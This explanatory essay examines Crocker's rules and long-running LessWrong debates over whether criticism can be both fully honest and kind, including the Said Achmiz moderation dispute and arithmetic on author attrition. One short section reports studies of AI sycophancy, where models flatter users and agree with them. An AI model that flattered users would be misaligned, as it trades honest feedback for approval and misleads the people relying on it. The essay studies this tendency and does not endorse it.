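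### Practising bluntness and kindness separately

The SL4 text calls the rules a discipline, and a plan for a rationalist meetup treats them as something to practise. Guests wear a yellow bandana if they want information put before niceness, and a green one if they want the reverse. Guides wear white and help others to be nicer or more informative. Everyone tries to talk to both yellow and green wearers. Guests can take off their bandanas at any time, whereas the SL4 text gives no way to withdraw from the rules.

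The plan separates four skills: speaking informatively, speaking kindly, hearing information without kindness and hearing kindness without information. Its author noted that bluntness takes skill too, because "You forgot to take your shoes off" makes the point faster than the same sentence with "moron" added. The author also saw a flaw in any gentle training for people who declare the rules. Beginners need critics to adjust their messages to what they can bear, which is the courtesy the rules are meant to remove. Nobody had run the plan when it appeared. A commenter thought the outcome very hard to predict, but said the plan could fail if guests drifted to topics that gave them no chance to practise the skills.

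### Blunt feedback from AI models

An AI model has no friendship to lose, so it should comply with a request for frankness more readily than a person would. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), prompts against sycophancy (the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them) cut the average positivity score of a small model's critiques from 49.4 to 25.3 or 34.9, depending on the prompt. These scores measure tone, and a less positive critique isn't necessarily more useful.

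Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people draft two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and randomly gave each person one of four versions of the same model as an adviser. One version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, one to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. The advisers could comment on the drafts but not rewrite them. In this experiment and a companion one on policy debates, people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, according to an AI grader that didn't know which adviser each writer had used.

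The study shows that people can dislike franker feedback without writing any better for it, but it doesn't show that frankness is useless. The accuracy-first version had instructions to stay respectful, so the study didn't test harshness. A complaint about headphones also leaves little room for the deep errors that a research draft can contain, and with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small improvement.

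### The missing comparison

None of these trials compared the same request with and without the declaration. Researchers could do so by taking research drafts with known errors and randomly attaching either a plain request for criticism or the same request plus Crocker's rules. They would count how many of the errors readers reported, and judges who did not know which request a reader had seen would rate how useful the comments were. Half the readers in each group should be able to comment anonymously, because Kuhn's form combined anonymity with the declaration.

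The researchers would also need to question the readers who said nothing. One participant in the LessWrong thread wanted to know how often people keep quiet about something useful that they would have said after a declaration. The researchers can't learn that by counting comments, because a declaration could attract three blunt critics and deter two careful ones.

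## Can criticism be both fully honest and kind?

Crocker's rules would be unnecessary if critics could always tell an author everything that mattered and still be kind. Rationalists have argued for more than fifteen years about whether they can. Those who want criticism to be unrestricted say that every rule about tone makes criticism harder to write, so some true criticisms go unsaid. They also say that readers learn something from an impatient comment that they would miss in a gentle one. Their opponents say that critics can nearly always change the tone and keep the content, so harshness is a lack of skill.

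Both sides tend to run together three claims:

- Kindness requires falsehood, because a kind critic must sometimes say things they don't believe.
- Kindness requires omission, because a kind critic must sometimes leave out true things that readers need.
- Kindness costs effort, although a kind critic can say everything truthfully.

Nobody can say every true thing, so "fully honest" here means that critics say nothing they disbelieve and omit nothing that would change a reader's view of the work. An honest forum can't require kindness if being kind requires falsehood, but if it takes only effort, members can consider whether the effort is worthwhile.

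### A culture that voices only objections

Yudkowsky's *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009) describes an online fundraising appeal he once ran for a nonprofit. People immediately posted to the mailing lists to explain why they would not give. Others did give, including one who sent $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, but none posted in support. Donors who looked at the lists the next day saw only arguments that they had made a mistake.

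Yudkowsky complained that his community tolerated disagreement but not agreement, and so would hear "some honest thoughts, but not others". He wanted people who agreed to say so. He did not ask anyone to soften an objection, so his essay gives little direct support to a niceness norm. But it shows that a critical culture can also leave out true and useful information. An author who reads ten objections can't tell whether the other readers agreed or lost interest. LessWrong now has a separate vote for agreement, which makes this easier to find out.

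*7 Vicious Vices of Rationalists*, a later essay, describes a local group that was good at finding fault with other cultures' holidays but could never celebrate Petrov Day, which honours a Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false. The essay defends resisting bad ideas, but adds that some people resist out of temperament or because they enjoy controlling a group's mood.

### Changing the tone and keeping the content

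Sebastian Marshall, who posted as lionhearted, applied Yudkowsky's complaint to tone in *Defecting by Accident*, published on LessWrong in December 2010. In game theory, defecting means acting against a partner instead of cooperating. Marshall claimed that analytical people often do this without meaning to, because most people take an unsoftened correction as a personal attack. He accepted that a critic sometimes has to make an enemy, but thought the critic should do so deliberately.

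Marshall rewrote several blunt remarks to show how easily critics could do better. In one case, a commenter had publicly pointed out that he had written "wizen" for "wisen". He would have preferred a friendly email explaining the difference, which would have told him everything he needed to know and taken the sender perhaps a minute. Other readers would not have seen the correction, which hardly matters for a spelling mistake but would matter for a false result.

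Another reader had told him that posts like his were more valuable with real-world examples, and that it was odd to read about a change of mind without the observations behind it. In Marshall's version, the reader thanks him and asks for an example of one claim. This is kinder, but it leaves out the judgement that the post is weaker without examples. An author could answer the question and still leave examples out of the next post. The reader could have included that judgement and still been kind by writing, "Thanks for this. I'd find it more convincing if you described what changed your mind."

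Marshall also imagined a meeting where somebody asks a presenter how the company could carry out a plan when it has neither the budget nor the skills. He suggested praising "an amazing idea" instead and wondering aloud how to find the money, so that the company would not miss the opportunity. Someone who thinks the idea is amazing can honestly say this, but someone who thinks it is hopeless would be misleading everyone in the room. Instead of either version, the questioner could say, "I don't think we have the budget for this. Have you found a way round that?"

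One of Marshall's rewrites takes only extra effort, another omits something, and the third may be false. A truthful and complete alternative was available each time, so none of them shows that kindness requires omission or falsehood. Sometimes the kinder comment is also more informative. When a reader told Marshall that his post was "not fully adapted yet" for the main page, he asked for a specific suggestion, which would have been both friendlier and more useful.

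According to Marshall, the most common objection in the comments was that pleasantries waste time, are insincere and bury the useful part. He urged people to be 10 per cent more gracious for a month and see how others responded. That could show whether the extra words were worth the time, but it wouldn't answer the objection about insincerity, since people can respond well to a compliment that isn't sincere.

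Other LessWrong users argued over an imaginary person called Sam, who will abandon a false belief only if nobody makes them admit to having been wrong. A gentle critic can correct the belief by sparing Sam that admission. One user preferred to force it, arguing that Sam's inability to admit error is a bigger problem than any single belief, and that experimental results will not always let Sam save face. The user had no idea how often this would work. Forcing the admission also means training Sam in a discipline that Sam has not agreed to, whereas people who declare Crocker's rules choose it.

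Gabriel Alfour (2023) writes in *For Civilization and Against Niceness* that people often told him his posts would meet less resistance if they were less adversarial. When he asked which passage he could cut or reword without changing the point, they couldn't name one. He concluded that they disliked the content. This is a good question to ask anyone who complains about tone, though a reader may fail to produce a better sentence because editing is hard.

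One of Alfour's readers thought academic reviewers could point out severe problems without upsetting authors unnecessarily, as long as they were anonymous, reviewed in private and could stop bad work from appearing. Forum critics write in public and can't block a post. They have to persuade readers, who may not notice how serious a gently worded objection is, while a reviewer can rely on an editor to act on it.

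### Impatience as evidence

Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, defended a sharper style of criticism in an argument with Duncan Sabien, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Davis doubted that ideas improve through nurturing and wrote that thoughts "grow better by being intelligently attacked". Sabien complained that Davis's comments were exhausting and said they could have been just as valuable without being so. He contrasted a critic who announces that you're wrong and sets out to prove it with one who says, "I don't think that's right, can we talk about why?"

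Davis answered that these openings convey different information. The combative critic sounds more confident and more interested in pursuing the point, and loses more status if the criticism is wrong. On this view, a gentle rewrite leaves out true information and may misstate how sure the critic is.

How much readers learn from impatience depends on what makes the critic impatient. Suppose a quarter of the flaws a critic comments on are serious. If the critic loses patience with 60 per cent of serious flaws and 10 per cent of minor ones, the chance that an impatient comment concerns a serious flaw is

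(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.67

If the critic also loses patience with half of the minor flaws, the chance is 0.29, barely above the original 0.25. These figures are invented, but the second critic may be more common on a rationalist forum. Yudkowsky suggested in *Tolerate Tolerance* that aspiring rationalists are probably more annoyed than average by the same flaw. Davis himself wrote that his manner was a habit that had worked for him, not the result of a sober weighing of costs and benefits, and that he was more inclined to answer comments that touched on a particular pet peeve. Newcomers, unlike regular readers, could not allow for that.

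A critic can also state the same information directly: "I'm about 95 per cent sure of this, and if I'm right your main result fails." Others can hold the critic to that statement, so it carries the reputational risk that Davis thought made confidence informative. Critics can say this under a norm against contempt, but not if they are always expected to profess doubt.

Davis defended attacking ideas, but he condemned critics who pretend not to understand in order to score points. Another user thought that young ideas need nurturing and mature ones need attacking, and expected Sabien to agree. Sabien named three people who he thought noticed errors as well as Davis did and alienated fewer authors. Davis replied that they were probably playing a different game, with a harsher penalty for alienating people. His reply doesn't rule out that a critic can find errors without alienating people, so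 the two disagreed largely about whether doing so is worth the effort.

### The hurt that no wording removes

In *Conversational Cultures* (2018), Ruby Bloom argued that the effect of blunt words depends on what people take them to mean. In what Bloom called Combat Culture, people tell each other flatly that they are wrong, and nobody takes it as contempt. In Nurture Culture, disagreement can feel like an attack, so people show goodwill when they disagree. Bloom's follow-up, *Combat vs Nurture Cultural Genesis*, describes the two cultures as fuzzy, overlapping clusters of behaviour.

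Bloom learned the combative style at an Orthodox Jewish school, where pairs of students spent hours attacking each other's readings of the Talmud. Daniel Ellsberg gives another example in his memoir of his years as a nuclear war planner. He was the youngest person at a meeting of the RAND research group, and when he gave an opinion, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg felt a warm glow and thought he had found a home.

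To show the appeal of nurturing, Bloom invented Alex Percy, a new analyst giving a first important presentation. In the harsher version, a senior manager says that Percy's assumption about sales would be very surprising, so it must be wrong. In the kinder version, the manager hadn't assumed this but can imagine it being true, and suggests accepting it for a few minutes to see what follows. The example shows why Percy would prefer the second meeting, but it can't show that tone and content are separable, because the first manager rejects the assumption while the second is willing to explore it.

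Bloom also argued that some of the hurt comes from the content of the criticism. A mistake is evidence of poor reasoning or poor information, so people who are publicly wrong lose some of others' esteem. The loss may be tiny, "but it can't be zero". Said Achmiz, a frequent LessWrong commenter, wrote that criticism punishes an author only where being criticised means losing face, and that this reflects badly on the place where it happens.

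Bloom is right that the loss can't disappear, but a community can affect its size, as Achmiz argues. The more often good researchers make visible mistakes, the less any one mistake reveals about the person who made it. Bloom suggested that mathematicians can be blunt because they all make errors and can all recognise them once somebody points them out. It is harder to settle whether a research agenda is mistaken, and its author may have spent years on it.

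Criticism can be both fully honest and kind if kindness means adding no hurt beyond what the judgement itself causes. A critic can then say that a research agenda rests on a false assumption and still be kind. If kindness required that the author lose nothing, critics would have to omit the criticism.

Bloom observed that Combat Culture looks efficient only because its members have already built trust, through friendship or through the habits of a field such as philosophy. Bloom also excluded from Combat Culture any group whose members feel threatened, which makes it harmless by definition. On a public forum, it is hard to know whether a stranger belongs to that culture. *Combat vs Nurture & Meta-Contrarianism* takes up Bloom's point that a blunt reply can signal acceptance, because it implies that two people no longer need the usual courtesies. Ellsberg recognised that signal from his student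 newspaper, but someone unfamiliar with it could easily have taken Kahn's remark as a dismissal.

### Trading truth for a welcoming space

The best-known rationalist defence of niceness, Scott Alexander's *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), prohibits lying. It answers an activist he called Andrew Cord, who thought that people fighting for an important cause should use whatever works. Alexander replied that it is wrong to use "lies, insults, and harassment", even to promote good social norms. He compared this restraint to a truce between Catholics and Protestants, in which each side gives up a weapon and both are better off. No authority has to enforce the truce if cooperative people seek each other out, exclude those who cheat and punish occasional breaches.

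Alexander was writing about tactics in political disputes and never asked critics to soften a true objection. His essay mocks Cord throughout. He did not discuss kind lies, such as praising a bad draft, but his version of niceness does not support the idea that kindness requires lying.

Alfour objected that Alexander had confused niceness with civility, by which Alfour meant following the rules whether or not it feels pleasant. He argued that a defence lawyer should not hesitate to embarrass the prosecution, and that researchers who avoid unpleasantness leave bad papers unrefuted. A commenter answered that Alfour was confusing niceness with agreement, since the lawyer can argue the case as vigorously as possible without screaming profanities at the other side. If that is all Alexander meant by niceness, he and Alfour want much the same behaviour from critics.

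A 2019 LessWrong post about organisations that pursue truth proposed a more demanding norm, that members give equal weight to their own needs, those of the person they are talking to and those of the organisation. Davis replied with an imaginary dialogue in which a moderator named Jill asks him to tone down his posts about a statistical fallacy, because some readers have guessed that he became interested in it through research on gender differences, and this makes them uncomfortable. He refuses, saying that his only duty on the site is to advance human rationality and that commenters should ignore one another's emotional needs.

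Jill wants Davis to say less about a true and relevant subject, though she doesn't accuse him of rudeness. The dialogue therefore supports the omission claim against any norm that protects readers from uncomfortable ideas, but it doesn't show that politeness requires omission.

The original post accepted that people can't seek truth in a space that bans upsetting arguments. It proposed a space where one person can say that a conversation makes them feel unsafe and leave, and another can say that the need for safety is getting in the way. It argued that most public forums for seeking truth should adopt this "in lieu of something like Crocker's rules". Davis didn't see how anyone could calculate the equal weights. The writer replied that moderators would publish enough explained decisions for members to learn where the line was. Until then, a cautious critic might leave out more than the moderators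 wanted.

Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, argued that people can hold truth sacred and still compromise. He gave the example of a hospital that treats saving lives as sacred but refuses to spend unlimited money on one child's heart transplant, because the money could save more people elsewhere. Davis thought this was a good analogy for choosing which truths to study, but not for telling someone that you respect them when you don't. He compared such a lie to chemotherapy, a poison that doctors should give only with solid evidence that it will help. Raemon replied that he was not advocating lying. He wanted people to learn to make themselves understood without putting listeners on the defensive, and to stop wasting dozens of hours on avoidable arguments.

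The two therefore agreed that critics should not lie, but disagreed over how suspicious to be of arguments for saying less. Davis expected that most people who claimed a true statement would reduce knowledge were rationalising cowardice or protecting somebody's ego. "You can just unilaterally tell the truth," he wrote. When another user asked why he was so certain, Davis answered that there is a simple explanation for how true statements spread knowledge, which is that people hear the evidence and evaluate it, while any harm to knowledge needs a more complicated explanation.

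It is fair to expect the person who wants silence to explain why, but the explanation can be simple. An author who feels attacked may defend a mistake or stop posting. How often harshness has that effect is an empirical question that Davis's argument can't settle.

### Who pays for kindness

In a LessWrong thread about women's experiences on the site, one reader had never heard of anyone leaving because a discussion was too polite, but another user had left one community largely because its norms placed too many requirements on anyone who wanted to voice a criticism. That user also had serious issues with a second community for similar reasons. One case doesn't show whether more people leave over politeness or rudeness.

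The user's main objection concerned effort and clarity, not censorship. The user argued that writers have limited effort to put into a comment, and effort that goes into being agreeable can't go into insight or clarity. Niceness in English also tends to mean avoiding direct reference to sensitive points, which makes the comment less clear. The first part of this argument supports the claim that kindness takes effort. The second comes closer to the omission claim, but it applies to hints and euphemisms, and a writer can be warm without either.

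Another LessWrong exchange distinguished more carefully between padding, which makes a comment longer, and softening the disagreement, which changes what the comment says. One user liked to add words such as "sorry" and "thank you", and someone wondered whether this explained why readers kept missing the point. The user answered sarcastically that such words could hardly make a comment incomprehensible. The other person admitted picturing deeper changes, such as softening the disagreement itself.

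The user who liked padding argued that too much of it merely annoys people, whereas too little hurts them. A critic replied that wasted time is a harm too, and that nobody can get it back. The user answered, without giving figures, that an accidental hurt usually wastes more time than a little padding would, because hurt people have to recover before they can rejoin the discussion. The user proposed starting with more padding and dropping it once people trust each other, much as a martial arts teacher holds back with beginners. Someone objected that this is how a martial art becomes a useless exercise for children.

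Even a little extra effort can keep people from offering criticism. Suppose a reader notices an error and is willing to spend 12 minutes reporting it. A blunt comment would take 10 minutes and a warm one 15, so if the forum insists on warmth, the reader won't report the error. The unreported error may be an important one, because people don't always spend more time on more important errors. A passing reader gains almost nothing from correcting a stranger's proof, however many other people rely on it.

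This argument counts against compulsory warmth, but it is a much weaker defence of harshness. Leaving out an insult usually makes a comment shorter. An angry critic may need a few minutes to calm down, and someone who often offends people by accident may need practice, but neither has to give up any of the criticism.

One LessWrong user distinguished critics who judge that bluntness matters more than niceness in a particular case from critics who say niceness isn't their concern because other people are free to ignore them. The time or effort that kindness takes can justify the first kind of critic when time is short or the error is urgent, but it doesn't justify the second kind in being unkind when kindness would take no extra time or effort.

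## Do harsh comments drive good authors away?

Kindness takes up critics' time, but harshness may drive some authors away from a forum. Many LessWrong users believe that harsh criticism has caused people to stop posting or never start. Showing that authors dislike harsh comments isn't enough to establish this, because people keep using sites despite disliking many things about them.

### The case against Socrates

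Duncan Sabien argued that harsh comments do drive good authors away in a 2023 LessWrong essay about the trial of Socrates, in which he sided with the jury. As Sabien tells it, Socrates could win any argument by demanding definitions and never offering one himself. Each question took him a moment, while the other person had to work out an answer and defend it. Sabien thought a city needs one or two people like this to point out obvious truths that others won't admit. But if the young copy them, he argued, anyone who tries to build something meets so many demands for explanation that building stops being worthwhile. The most sensitive builders leave first, along with those least attached to the place. Each remaining builder then faces more critics, so the next most sensitive leave too. Sabien called this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

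He based the essay on a comment by Vaniver, a longtime user who sits on the board of the organisation that runs LessWrong. When little new material was appearing, some commenters had proposed being even harsher to authors to get better work from them. Vaniver asked authors what would get them to write more. They told him that they didn't post because "putting up with harsh comments is a huge drawback". He added that the commenter they complained about most did not write posts.

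Vaniver at least asked the authors themselves, but he gave no figures and summarised all their answers in one sentence some years later. People who have to explain why they aren't writing will also look for an obstacle, so a writer who has run out of ideas, or who gets more attention on a personal blog, could sincerely blame the comments.

One of Sabien's readers co-founded a summer programme connected to the rationalist community and left after two years, tired of armchair critics. The reader then built a second programme with people who had never heard of rationality, and they helped instead of belittling the work. This story is more telling because the same person did similar work among two groups, though the reader admitted to simplifying it. Another reader also found LessWrong's Socratic critics annoying but didn't want them gone, because a readiness to correct errors is part of what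 makes the site interesting.

### Sneering and empty praise

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, banned the commenter Said Achmiz for three years. Habryka (2025) justified the ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* by describing two "attractors", or states that online communities tend to slide into.

In the sneer attractor, people gather to mock others without saying exactly what is wrong. Each reader can fill in a different complaint, so the group seems to agree when it doesn't. Habryka feared that if LessWrong became like this, fewer people would post new ideas and fewer would visit to find them, until the site quietly died.

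In what he calls the LinkedIn attractor, members praise one another and keep their disputes private. They all gain from protecting one another's reputations, but outsiders lose because they rely on those reputations to decide whom to trust.

Habryka agreed with the many users who thought Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from empty praise. He was more worried about sneering, and described how a typical exchange went wrong. Achmiz asks a short question under a post. It may look innocent, but the author will seem negligent if they ignore it. The author writes a long reply, which Achmiz dismisses as inadequate or as proof of his point. The author tries again and gets the same response. Eventually somebody asks what standard the author has failed to meet, and Achmiz says he is only discussing the subject, not judging anyone. By then the author feels that many people on LessWrong hate them, and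 "probably" doesn't post again.

Voting may also discourage authors. In Habryka's account, readers usually upvote the opening question, but three replies down almost the only voters are the moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz. An author whose replies are downvoted could mistake those few votes for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka had not looked at the voting records and said he wasn't confident that this was happening.

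Anyone can check the earlier steps by reading old threads. The causal claim depends on the last step, that the author stops posting, and Habryka did not count how often that happened.

The two sides argued most about a 2018 thread under Benjamin Hoffman's post on how to explain things, which used yeast as its example. Hoffman had complained that schools teach skills unconnected to pupils' ordinary lives and unlike those people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz put the two passages side by side and wrote "Hm." He later explained his point, which was that the stories are fiction. He also doubted that anyone could make good cider from what Hoffman had written. Hoffman eventually gave up in frustration and planned to delete such threads in future.

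Habryka wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much of the thinking. Achmiz replied that he had written more than a dozen further comments on the subject, totalling nearly 6,000 words. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, an 18,000-word answer published on 30 May, Davis (2026) added that Habryka had called one of those comments "a great comment" at the time. Achmiz and Davis are right about this, but the thread also shows that a critic can put in a great deal of work and still wear an author out.

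It also shows that the dispute had little to do with insults. "Hm" is not blunt, because it states no judgement, and whether it is harsh depends on how much contempt the reader hears in it. A commenter on Davis's answer thought Achmiz could have made the same point without contempt by asking, "Doesn't this fall apart as soon as we notice you're talking about fiction?" and adding, "What am I missing?"

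### What ten short comments cost

Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well enough to satisfy most readers takes about five times as long as writing it. To see what that could mean, take an invented case in which ten readers each spend six minutes on a short critical comment. The readers have spent an hour between them. The author needs

10 × 6 × 5 = 300 minutes

or five hours. Now suppose that half of the author's answers draw another six-minute comment, half of the answers to those do the same, and so on. The total doubles:

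5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 hours

An author might spend ten hours writing a post and another ten defending it, while all the critics together spend two. Habryka compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. A persistent critic could exhaust almost any author this way, however good the writing. The critic could also stop at any time without anyone thinking less of them, while readers expect the author to keep answering.

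Nobody has measured how long comments take to answer compared with how long they take to write, but the ratio must vary enormously. A reader may need a minute to report that the sum in equation 17 should start from 1, and the author can fix it in seconds. The one-word comment "Examples?" takes two seconds to write, but answering it takes a few minutes if the author had examples in mind and perhaps a whole afternoon if not. So a high ratio can be a sign that the post left something out.

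Achmiz made a similar point about Habryka's comparison with university seminars, where people who keep asking easily answered questions lose their colleagues' respect. He invited readers to look up all his requests for examples and count how many had been readily answered. If few had, he argued, he wasn't that sort of questioner. The count would be useful, but some authors may have had examples and not bothered to reply.

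Davis thought it was irrelevant that finding a hole in an argument is usually easier than filling it, because an honest author should be glad to hear about the hole. Readers can downvote silly questions, and thorough answers often earn more karma than the questions, so authors get some reward for the extra work.

This is a good defence of asking questions, but it doesn't answer the claim that harsh comments drive authors away. Someone with a job and a half-finished draft can welcome every question and still decide not to post because they can't spare another five hours. One of Davis's readers worried particularly about conscientious friends, who feel they must deal with every minor objection and burn out before they reach the ideas they wanted to discuss. Davis replied that a conscientious person should want the minor objections as well, and that he was happy to leave some unanswered for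 readers to judge. That works for authors who can leave a question unanswered, but these friends find that hard.

### Does it matter whether the critic was right?

In Habryka's post, people who find LessWrong unrewarding typically complain that commenters tear apart a point that isn't important to the argument and imply that they are cleverer than the author. Davis noticed that these people don't say the commenters are wrong, and he inferred that bad arguments and misrepresentation were not a widespread problem on the site. He also objected to Habryka's treating criticism as a punishment, since a forum exists for people to argue with each other.

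Davis's point is relevant to how much a forum should regret losing authors, but not to whether they left, because accurate criticism can drive an author away as easily as mistaken criticism can. His inference is shaky, though, because Habryka was summarising conversations, not a survey. Sabien, for one, did say that Achmiz's comments were often illogical.

A critic can also be right and still waste the author's time. A commenter on Davis's answer gave the example of someone who says they need to fill the car with gas and is told they mean the tank, not the seats. In comments that Habryka reprinted, the moderator Raymond Arnold (Raemon) wrote that one of the most common complaints he heard about LessWrong was nitpicking that seemed to miss the point. Davis suspected that many authors call an objection trivial because they can't answer it, and he wanted readers to decide which objections matter.

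Vaniver replied to Davis that Davis and Achmiz seemed to think some downsides should be given no weight. Vaniver and Habryka thought those downsides were real, and that the question was how heavily to weigh them. Davis answered that he didn't literally give hurt feelings zero weight. But he thought a community should encourage people to live up to an ideal of welcoming correction, and that talk of tradeoffs gives them an excuse not to try. He counted Crocker's rules as part of that ideal.

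Vaniver thought Crocker's rules defeat their own purpose when a well-known person declares them. People have many reasons to call a celebrity a moron besides having spotted a mistake, so the declaration attracts people who enjoy being cruel, and eventually the messages aren't worth reading. So he thought the rules made most sense for private messages.

Davis and Vaniver also disagreed about resilience. Davis thought people could learn to take criticism and that a site about rationality shouldn't exclude its toughest members for the sake of the most sensitive. Vaniver agreed that resilience was valuable but asked which environment produces more of it. Demanding resilience from newcomers might teach it, or it might only drive away those who don't have it yet.

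If the harm came from one commenter, Achmiz, authors could block him, and eight had. Davis thought blocking was enough. Habryka thought authors couldn't comfortably ignore Achmiz, who had written in 2020 that an author who doesn't answer simple requests for clarification should be "interpreted as ignorant". Davis pointed out that Achmiz had also told people to downvote and ignore comments they found unproductive. Sabien complained that Achmiz and Davis publicly called people cowards for blocking, which discouraged authors from doing it. Davis replied that he supported the blocking feature, though he thought onlookers could reasonably be a little suspicious of an author who used it.

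Another author in that discussion hadn't known the feature existed. Newcomers, who have the least reason to stay, can't block anyone from their front-page posts because they don't have enough karma.

### Who stopped posting?

Habryka wrote that many of LessWrong's top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason for not wanting to post or comment there. Achmiz answered that nobody had produced a single example. Habryka then found one: Sabien had written that he kept an essay off the site because he had no way to keep Achmiz out of the discussion. Achmiz accepted this case but remained doubtful about the rest. He argued that if someone claims to have seen many white ravens but keeps pointing at black ones, listeners should start to doubt that person's eyesight.

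He had some grounds for this. Two months before the ban, Habryka had named four discouraged authors besides himself, and "dozens of others". Davis checked the names:

- Scott Alexander had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience of him. He later said he didn't recall discussing the matter with Habryka but basically trusted Habryka's memory.
- Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz turned from negative to positive once he learned that the disagreeableness was deliberate.
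- Elizabeth van Nostrand did think it would be good if Achmiz left.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't respond to Davis's enquiry.

Other established authors disliked Achmiz's comments but kept using the site. In 2023 one of them, Lukas Gloor, called Achmiz's questions among the most off-putting things about LessWrong. A year later Gloor had liked several of Achmiz's comments and couldn't remember any recent ones that had bothered him.

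The best evidence for a wider effect is a tally by Arnold, which Habryka quoted in his exchange with Achmiz. Arnold could recall complaints from seven users who had more than 2,000 karma and weren't moderators. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left. Three or four others called him a central example of a pattern that made them take part less or kept them from having important conversations. Outsiders can't check these private reports, and Arnold didn't say how many users had never complained. Still, the reports describe changes in behaviour, which most of the public complaints don't.

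Hoffman's case shows how hard it is to tell why an author left. In a discussion under *Three Missing Cakes or One Turbulent Critic*, Habryka guessed that Achmiz had played a "non-trivial role" in Hoffman's leaving. But Davis counted more than 20 posts by Hoffman in the two years after the yeast argument. The argument may have gradually discouraged him, or he may have left for other reasons.

sunwillrise, in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, listed several well-known writers who were posting less and suspected that Achmiz had contributed "at least a bit" to what the site had lost. One of the supposed departures turned out to be an April Fool's joke.

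Sting (2025), in *Which Top Authors Did Said Achmiz Drive Away*, searched the ban post and its comments for top authors who had left because of Achmiz and found none. Sting excluded Sabien because Habryka had said that Sabien's dispute with Achmiz played no substantial part in the decision to ban him. Sting acknowledged that this method misses people who have left for good, since they don't comment on posts. One former lurker did return to say that Achmiz was perhaps an eighth of the reason for drifting away, and that the effort of learning the site's concepts mattered more. Even a factor that small could tip someone who is already undecided.

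Harsh critics can also attract authors. Anna Salamon, who has run the Center for Applied Rationality, told Davis that she had wanted to publish a series of posts on LessWrong partly because she expected Achmiz to check whether they made sense. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote that the site had become less valuable to her over the previous year and that she had found Achmiz far above average at specific criticism. At least one user announced they were leaving LessWrong in protest at the ban. A full count of the authors lost to harshness would have to subtract those whom harsh critics attract or keep.

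Habryka told Achmiz that he would have made the same decision even if no top author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis objected that if the comments endangered the site, prominent authors ought to have complained, so a lack of complaints should have made Habryka less sure.

### One hundred would-be authors

Even if harsh comments drive authors away, a forum might be better off without some of those authors. A change in who takes part (a selection effect) can raise the average quality of posts while reducing the number of good ones.

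In a hypothetical group of 100 people who are each thinking of writing one post, 40 would write a good post and 60 a poor one. If harsh comments put off a quarter of the good authors and half of the poor ones, 30 good posts and 30 poor ones remain. The forum has lost ten good posts, but the share of good posts has risen from 40 to 50 per cent. A regular reader, who sees only the posts that remain, might well conclude that harshness works.

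All these figures are invented, and the outcome changes with the assumption about who is most easily put off:

| Authors put off by harsh comments | Good posts | Poor posts | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Half of the poor authors only | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| A quarter of the good, half of the poor | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Two-fifths of each | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| Half of the good, a quarter of the poor | 20 | 45 | 31% |

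Harsh comments raise a forum's average quality only if poor authors are more sensitive to harshness than good ones. If sensitivity is unrelated to quality, the forum shrinks but its average quality stays the same. If good authors are more sensitive, the forum shrinks and its average quality falls.

Davis expected something like the second row. He argued that people who care whether they are right want criticism, so a site that bans a critic like Achmiz will attract people who don't care. Sabien expected something closer to the last row, because he knew of brilliant writers who wouldn't go near LessWrong. Good authors may have more readers elsewhere and so less need to put up with a hostile audience. They may also be quicker to see the flaws in their own drafts. Vaniver recalled reading about an ethics class whose students were very good at finding fault with policies but very reluctant to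 design any, though he had lost the source. None of these arguments measures how authors' sensitivity to criticism relates to the quality of their work.

Harsh comments can also improve the work of authors who stay. In the 30–30 case, they would have to turn ten of the 30 remaining poor posts into good ones to make up for the ten they drove away. That could happen. Davis described a long email exchange in which Achmiz persuaded him to drop a favorite analogy, which he thought made the passage clearer but less engaging. But Davis already trusted Achmiz as a friend, and they were writing in private. A stranger criticized the same way in public may give up sooner.

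How people read determines whether the average quality of posts or the number of good ones matters more. People who read every new post benefit from a higher average, while those who read only what others have upvoted hardly notice the poor posts and lose more when good ones disappear.

### Are excellent communities harsh?

A reader in the ban thread thought the dispute depended on whether places known for excellence and intellectual progress generally have harsh, blunt criticism, and whether it helps make them excellent. Few people, the reader thought, were trying to answer that question. One user replied that the answer was clearly no. This user wrote that people can be honest and critical without being unpleasant, and that those who think otherwise lack the skill, but named no such places as examples.

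Vaniver told Davis that early members of the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in London in the seventeenth century, thought seriously about one another's feelings because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. He admitted that he was relying mainly on one historian. Davis, who said he was no specialist either, had always understood that the society succeeded because of the experimental method. He took the society's motto, which means "take no one's word for it", to imply that members sometimes had to disappoint people who wanted to be believed.

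A third participant, who had read some of the original sources about 20 years earlier, suggested how both could be true. Gentlemen of the period cared about their reputations and might fight a duel over an accusation of lying. The new etiquette let them check one another's experiments without giving offence, because everyone was supposed to check everything. A member who couldn't reproduce a result would report that he had got a different one, without questioning the other man's honesty. If this is accurate, the society made it safe to contradict people by forbidding insults, which is close to bluntness without harshness.

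The example of one society isn't enough to settle the question. Ellsberg's delight at being flatly contradicted at RAND shows that rougher manners have suited some talented people. Studying only famous communities also leaves out those that failed. If most harsh societies collapsed within a few years and one flourished, historians would probably write about that one.

### Data that would test the claim

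LessWrong's records could answer much of this question. Researchers would need differences in harshness that have nothing to do with the quality of the post, which they might find by comparing days when a prolific critic happened to be away with other days. Just checking whether authors post less after receiving harsh comments could mislead, because weak posts probably attract more of them, and people who write weak posts may be more likely to give up anyway.

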